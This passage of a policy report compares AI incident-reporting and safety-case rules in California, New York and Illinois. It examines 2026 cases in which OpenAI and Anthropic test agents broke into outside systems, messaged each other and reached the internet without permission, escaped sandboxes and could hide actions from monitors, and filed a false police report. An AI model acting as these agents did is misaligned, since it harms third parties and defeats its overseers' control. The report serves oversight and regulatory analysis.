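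The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

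An auditor could find a company compliant with its framework without deciding whether the framework made its models safe. The FAA's review of MCAS had the same limitation, because the FAA checked whether Boeing had followed the certification rules. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could catch a company that had described its safeguards inaccurately, as FirstEnergy did with its inspections at Davis-Besse.

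The table lists the duties in all three states. The civil penalties shown are maximums, and those of $1 million or more apply only to large developers.

| Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a large frontier developer | Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Public | In force from January 2026 in California, 2027 in New York and 2028 in Illinois; material changes published within 30 days | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
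| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Public | Before or at release | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
| Large developer's assessment of risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: Financial Services office. Illinois: emergency management agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
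| Critical safety incident | Date, reasons it qualifies and a short description | The same agencies, plus the attorney general in Illinois | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure of the incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
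| Large developer building, releasing or running a frontier model in New York or Illinois | Statement of identity, addresses, main owners and contacts | New York: Financial Services office. Illinois: emergency management agency | On file from January 2027; renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| Annual audit of a large developer in Illinois | Auditor's report, with redactions | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it; audits begin in 2028 | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

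### When the clock starts

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois's 72-hour limit is considerably shorter than California's 15 days. The two periods also start at different points. California's runs from "discovering" the incident, a word the Act does not define, while Illinois's runs from when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

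New York uses the same test but also starts the clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which mentioned only the determination. With that trigger alone, a company could have delayed its report by putting off the determination.

Suppose a developer's logs show on 1 March that a model has probably deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, and investigators confirm this on 11 March. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. California's deadline would be 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it appeared in the logs, or 26 March if the developer discovered it only when investigators confirmed it.

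A report due by the shorter deadline needs very little analysis. The developer has to give the event's date, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly, and may amend the report later. This resembles the first stage of a staged disclosure, but none of the three Acts sets a date for a full analysis of the cause or of the changes that would prevent a repeat. A state agency could therefore receive a prompt report of an AI incident and then wait indefinitely for the explanation. By contrast, after the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC asked for urgent answers within 15 days and a wider review within 60.

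New York could fill this gap without a new law. Its office may issue regulations requiring further reporting, and under the Act these could cover information after a critical safety incident.

### Summaries and full analyses

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. The office has no equivalent of HSE's section 27 power or the NRC's power to require sworn answers. The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Officials who find a summary vague would have to rely on the developer's cooperation, unless the attorney general sued and obtained documents through the courts.

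New York's office also receives summaries by default. It can make rules about information that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and the Act specifically mentions sending developers' frameworks to the office. This wording may be broad enough for the office to require full risk assessments by regulation, though a developer could argue that such a rule went beyond the Act. Every large developer must also give the office a contact to answer its inquiries, but the Act sets no deadline for the answers.

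In Illinois the auditor can see far more than the state can. Officials get a redacted audit report, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act gives officials no clear right to an unredacted copy, though legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold one, because they exempted such copies from freedom of information requests. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the 30 days start only when the developer receives the report.

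Employees can give the state information that their company does not send. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general. New York's Act has no such protection. California and Illinois also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. Staff reports could expose a misleading summary, but only if someone inside the company recognises the problem and is willing to report it.

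California added two laws on outside assessment of AI on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (California Legislature, 2026) provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. It is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

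California will at first learn little more about any particular model from these laws. CalMatters reports that SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system for choosing and regulating verifiers. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. The laws may matter more if California later makes assessments compulsory, because it would already have a pool of approved assessors. HSE's backlog of offshore safety cases is a reason to build that capacity before setting a deadline.

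### Penalties and the power to stop a model

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports and report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them.

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than that, and for a bigger company it would be a much smaller share of a day's revenue. Several violations could cost more, and a lawsuit might damage the company's reputation. But a developer that expected to lose weeks of sales by delaying a release would have little financial reason to delay.

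New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence with their disclosure statements. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The specific penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The statement identifies the company and its owners but contains no information about whether the model is safe, and the office can't refuse a statement because a model is too dangerous.

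The developer's own framework may be a stronger restraint. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a model that crosses some threshold, releasing that model would break the law in all three states once their framework duties are in force. But under these laws, a company can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. By contrast, when the operator of a British offshore platform makes a material change to its safety case, the regulator must accept the change before it takes effect.

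Only SB 53 could be enforced in 2026, because the other two laws were not yet in effect. Outsiders could most easily spot a breach by comparing a company's framework with its release report. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from January 2027. New York will publish its first such report in 2028, and Illinois by January 2029.

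### Burden, secrecy and federal pre-emption

Technology companies have objected most to outside assessment. In August 2026, California legislators amended SB 813, a framework for verification organisations, to remove a proposed standards commission and make clear that developers did not have to take part. The software trade group BSA still called the framework premature. AI safety groups supported an earlier version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Supporters of the Illinois law argued that the scale of the possible harm justified compulsory duties. Its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, said the state had "a responsibility to confront the catastrophic risks", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

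The objection about burden is weak when applied to the basic reporting duties. These duties mostly fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can reuse their system cards and write one framework for all three states. The California Legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Annual audits and assessments by verifiers will cost more because outsiders have to examine internal records. That cost is easier to justify if auditors test the risk assessments than if they mainly check that the company has published the right documents.

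Keeping full assessments secret is a more serious problem. California's legislators justified the exemption from public records law by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness from the public, but a weaker one for giving the state only a summary, since the same exemption could protect a full assessment. A state agency might be hacked, but legislators could limit that risk by letting officials read the assessment on the company's premises, a condition Illinois already lets developers impose on auditors.

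The companies' broadest argument is that the federal government should set one rule for the whole country. A federal executive order has challenged state AI laws that impede interstate commerce or conflict with federal policy. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order does not itself override state law, and any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. The article advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements would remain fully in force in the near term. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

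All three states have also prepared for federal rules that do not override their own. California and New York may let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, even if that standard does not require a report to the state. New York would still have to receive a copy of each incident report at the same time as federal authorities. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois would accept federal compliance only if the federal rules also required equivalent independent audits.

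These provisions address much of the complaint about duplicate reports. If California accepted a federal standard, however, it could lose direct access to incident reports and have to rely on federal officials to pass on urgent warnings. New York avoids that delay by requiring developers to send it a copy at the same time, which adds almost no burden for them.

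## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models, and in September Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal in June. US senators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded explanations, but the companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume training. In June, by contrast, the federal government had restricted two Anthropic models without first explaining why.

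### From breach to disclosure

The table gives the dates of the main incidents, with Australian events in local time.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later paused some training |
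| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic paused some tests and training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia took the portal offline on 15 September |
| Anthropic agents submit US visa applications | May to August | Late September | Unclear | By 17 October | The government told Anthropic to help those affected |

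OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach quickly once it knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI identified its agents' role the next day and disclosed it the day after that. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so the public knew about the attack for five days before learning whose agents had carried it out.

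The longer delay came before the breach. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. At Davis-Besse, too, the people who might have understood the warning signs did not receive them. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does little good if the people who see the first signs don't recognise them as an incident.

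Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the three breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest evaluation therefore began 91 to 120 days before the public heard about them.

Anthropic also took some time to notice the visa applications. Its agents submitted 20 incomplete applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that an agent sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, and that Anthropic detected these incidents in late September. That was at least three weeks after the last visa test and up to nearly five months after the first. Officials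 had not processed any of the applications, and the agents had not compromised government systems.

More old incidents may surface. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is checking tests as far back as November 2025. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An incident from the start of that period could be almost a year old when OpenAI finds it. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company could still meet it by reporting such an incident promptly once found.

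### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

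OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity staff began work on it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

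Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. He complained about OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without the company's email.

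The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia, which took the portal offline five days later. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that attackers using AI now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, down from two and a half years. Even if his figures are only roughly right, 29 days is a long time to keep a known weakness from the organisation that can fix it.

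Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. It is reasonable for a company to check before making claims about what its agent read. But Services Australia did not need those answers to protect the portal. It took the portal offline as a precaution on the day it confirmed the weakness, while its staff were still investigating. OpenAI could have reported the weakness in August and sent its findings later, a simple form of staged disclosure.

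Kwon conceded the point and said OpenAI had learned to inform those affected "even with partial information". It had just done so with another hack, alerting the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which OpenAI did not have for the June test, so the quicker notice reflects better detection as well as a change of policy.

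In September OpenAI had also introduced its own timetable for publishing incidents. It allows six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official who quoted it in one of the released emails. Counted from 12 August, the 12-day period would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. If California's law applied to breaches that injure nobody, its 15-day limit for critical safety incidents would have ended on 27 August.

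On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, AI developers will have to report breaches by a deadline and meet safety and security standards, and a new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. This matters because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and fear of punishment could discourage companies from doing such searches.

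The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends. It has not said how long the reporting period will be. Head Topics reports that the June breach broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for it.

### What American authorities asked

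Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response to it, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he also requested records of the company's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. Hawley set a deadline of 1 October for the answers and records.

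On 10 September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the risks of OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesman replied to both senators the same day, saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). His statement did little to address Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had removed important details from that report.

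Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have published answers to the 16 questions. It is also unclear whether the agencies received the access that Van Hollen wanted. A senator's letter does not compel a reply, so OpenAI could miss the deadline without breaking the law. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, the day the answers were due, so even punctual answers would have come too late to influence that decision.

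The FTC has stronger powers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The investigation had reportedly been under way for months. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That was 85 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach and 13 days after it resumed training.

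Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. It would be harder to shade the truth under oath than in a blog post, though FirstEnergy's false answers to the NRC show that an oath does not guarantee honesty. The FTC mainly wants to know whether the companies misled consumers or failed to take reasonable precautions, and it could answer both questions without deciding whether the next training run is safe.

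The White House took up incident reporting in October. President Trump had just set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to RMF24, the task force said after the visa incidents that companies must report such events at once and repair the damage, but it specified no penalties. Clayton said on 17 October that he was considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, which makes them due by 1 February 2027. The European Commission also asked about the incidents, using its separate powers over AI models.

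### Who paused training, and who restarted it

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. The company immediately suspended work in its research clusters where its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August without saying when the two weeks had begun. The company also attributed the slowdown to evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

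OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That was two days after it published its full account of the Hugging Face incident and 12 days before Hawley sent his questions.

Anthropic announced its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

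In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced a second training pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as later saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September, five days before the announcement.

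Reports give different dates for when the model got out. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, while Press Trust of India gives 20 September. The later date fits better with OpenAI's count. If the earlier date were right, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, so the company fixed the flaws they used and barred internet access during training. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out that a persistent agent could find a harder route, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

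OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research had described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The two groups had found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches.

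**No public account of the restart mentions any authority reviewing a safety analysis beforehand.** OpenAI may have briefed officials privately. California may also have received a confidential summary under SB 53, but the state had no power to block the restart, and OpenAI described the decision to resume as its own. The company had much of the material for a safety case, including test results and a list of new safeguards. A regulator with the power to delay the restart could have asked why those results made training safe enough and waited for METR and Redwood to check the repairs.

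### The June order against Anthropic

The government had already shown that it could act within a day. TechCentral reports that on 12 June it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for all users in response.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Fable 5 was still unavailable, although the two products use the same underlying model and Fable 5 has more safeguards. The government seems to have cared more about who used the model than about which safeguards it had.

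OpenAI was negotiating with the same officials. On 26 June it announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and giving early access only to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to the government choosing his customers.

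On 3 August, 52 days after the order against Anthropic, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking it to explain its policy on restricting AI models. They requested an answer within 30 days and criticised a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk. They argued that customers who feared sudden interruptions might switch to Chinese models, and wanted Congress to put the rules into law. By then, the White House had reportedly finished a framework for testing models but had not published its contents.

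A government can be right to restrict a system before the analysis is complete. HSE and the NRC can also do this, but under published rules that let the recipient object to the order. A developer that doesn't know which danger prompted an order can't show that it has removed the danger, and outsiders can't judge whether the government lifted the order too early or too late.

The June order restricted access to finished products, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A similar order against OpenAI would probably not have stopped the tests that led to the breach. Yet the government chose to use its power over access to products and left internal testing to the companies, even after it became clear in July that tests could harm outsiders.

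### Did OpenAI know?

Hawley's central charge is that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior and let the evaluations continue anyway", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself. The agents first used their unauthorised message board on 12 May, 68 days before the July alert. Between those dates, the company resumed testing after the outage.

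OpenAI replies that nobody understood the wider implications at the time, but accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. By its account, employees knew about the behaviour, but the people who restarted the tests did not grasp it. If so, the company was careless about passing on warnings. That is a lesser fault than knowingly accepting the danger, but it could have the same consequences for Hugging Face.

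The outside investigation was too limited to settle the matter. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, unpaid by the company, spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour or review its internal investigation. Hawley added that they had been unable to question the research model involved in 95% of the attack activity. OpenAI therefore still needs to answer his questions, even though it has published a report.

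The companies' conduct afterwards is easier to defend. OpenAI suspended valuable work without being ordered to, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It said the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data, and it found no evidence that the agent in Australia had seen patient records. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. At the Australian hearing, both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting. Anthropic said it would already tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

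OpenAI said it had spent the time before its September email "validating and investigating the facts", but Albanese said it had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach supports his criticism. It disclosed that much more serious and complicated incident two days after the alert and published the full report 36 days later. It may have moved faster then because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, while nobody in Australia knew there had been an incident.

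OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its own staff. When its monitors raise the most severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that the NRC's managers applied at Davis-Besse. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it tested the monitors on an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to improve them. The company can also change the 30-minute rule at any time, because no regulator has made it binding.

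## The safety cases and risk reports that AI developers write

On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training its most advanced models, OpenAI proposed that developers should need "structured safety documentation" to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, though these can be months apart. A regulator who asked either company for its analysis at the end of 2026 could get much more than test scores. But beyond what the law requires, the companies decide what the analysis covers, who reads it and when they finish it.

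### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the later use of a model inside or outside the company, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. A developer should explain how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it keeps the model contained and how it would notice misbehaviour.

Much of the detail is about how a model could defeat these precautions. Models can learn to cheat on badly designed training tasks, so AI agents and human reviewers should look for such tasks and fix them. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also test the sandbox, the closed environment in which models run, by having partly trained models attack it, and should keep tamper-proof records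 of agents' actions.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team then looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must activate a prepared plan to pause every affected run. This rule would give the safety case real force, because training could not continue after the argument for its safety had failed.

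The guidelines provide much less for outside scrutiny. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. Accounts of the guidelines do not make clear whether the auditors would come from outside OpenAI, and they mention no regulator or other outside recipient. OpenAI proposes to notify third parties affected by a serious incident as soon as possible and to publish its findings after investigating.

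A dissent report is a sensible way to keep a safety case from becoming the paperwork exercise that the Nimrod Review condemned, but the dissenter works for the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had co-written a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI models that scheme against their developers. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a dissenter from outside the company would not risk their job, though they might worry about losing a contract.

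The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power was not concentrated at one level of management. He thought the full list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. On 18 November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. By then a regulator could have asked for an actual training safety case, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

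### System cards and the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a separate set of documents for models that the company releases. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. When it published the framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

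OpenAI's framework divides dangerous abilities into tiers. In hacking, for example, a model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources or assists attacks that use known methods. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before release, OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools or prompts may bring out more.

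If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. This justification has most of the parts of a safety case, and a regulator would learn more from it than from a list of results. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or similar reports, but does not promise to publish the justification.

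A system card mainly records what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. For example, a card might report that a model completed three of 20 hacking exercises. A safety case would also have to explain why the exercises resemble real attacks, why a more skilful user could not have got a much higher score, and why the model's remaining ability is tolerable.

The framework also has gaps. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. Much of it may therefore not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

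Vague promises make such documents hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the novelty of the technology cannot fully explain the low scores. The study assessed written commitments, not what companies did.

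Stelling and colleagues objected in particular to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which limit what a regulator can verify. Under OpenAI's later framework, the company "may" consult outside experts and considers their recommendations on accepting a risk "as available and appropriate", so a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken either commitment.

### Anthropic's risk reports

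Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Each report should describe the ways a model could cause severe harm, the evidence about them, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It should also review past decisions, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic intends to describe all the risk from its models, including risks that competitors' models also pose.

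The public gets the report with some redactions. According to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, outside reviewers see an unredacted or minimally redacted version and publish their assessment. At first Anthropic promised only to "work towards" regular outside review. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

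METR used this kind of access to examine one part of the August 2026 report. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A regulator with only Anthropic's report would not have known that METR disagreed about the threshold.

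The company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The report also downgraded a verdict that Anthropic had given in February. Any analysis that assumed the filters were running everywhere would have had the same fault as the offshore safety case based on out-of-date drawings.

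A worrying risk report would not necessarily lead Anthropic to slow down or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also said that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly precautions, including delaying its Mythos model. These precautions are evidence of the company's intentions, which a regulator cannot enforce.

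| Document | What it covers | Who can read it | When the company produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training safety case | Reinforcement learning of frontier models | Senior leaders, internal oversight bodies and auditors | Before a run starts or continues |
| OpenAI's system card | Test results and safeguards for a released model | The public | When a model launches |
| Anthropic's risk report | Risks from Anthropic's models on a set date | The public, with redactions; outside reviewers see more | Every three to six months |

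### Tracing one claim

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a published safety case because it presents its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a series of numbered claims. One of the most important is that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Roughly, this means that a model is very unlikely to have secret harmful aims that affect its behaviour in most situations.

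Anthropic devotes about 12 pages to the claim and supports it with four narrower ones:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
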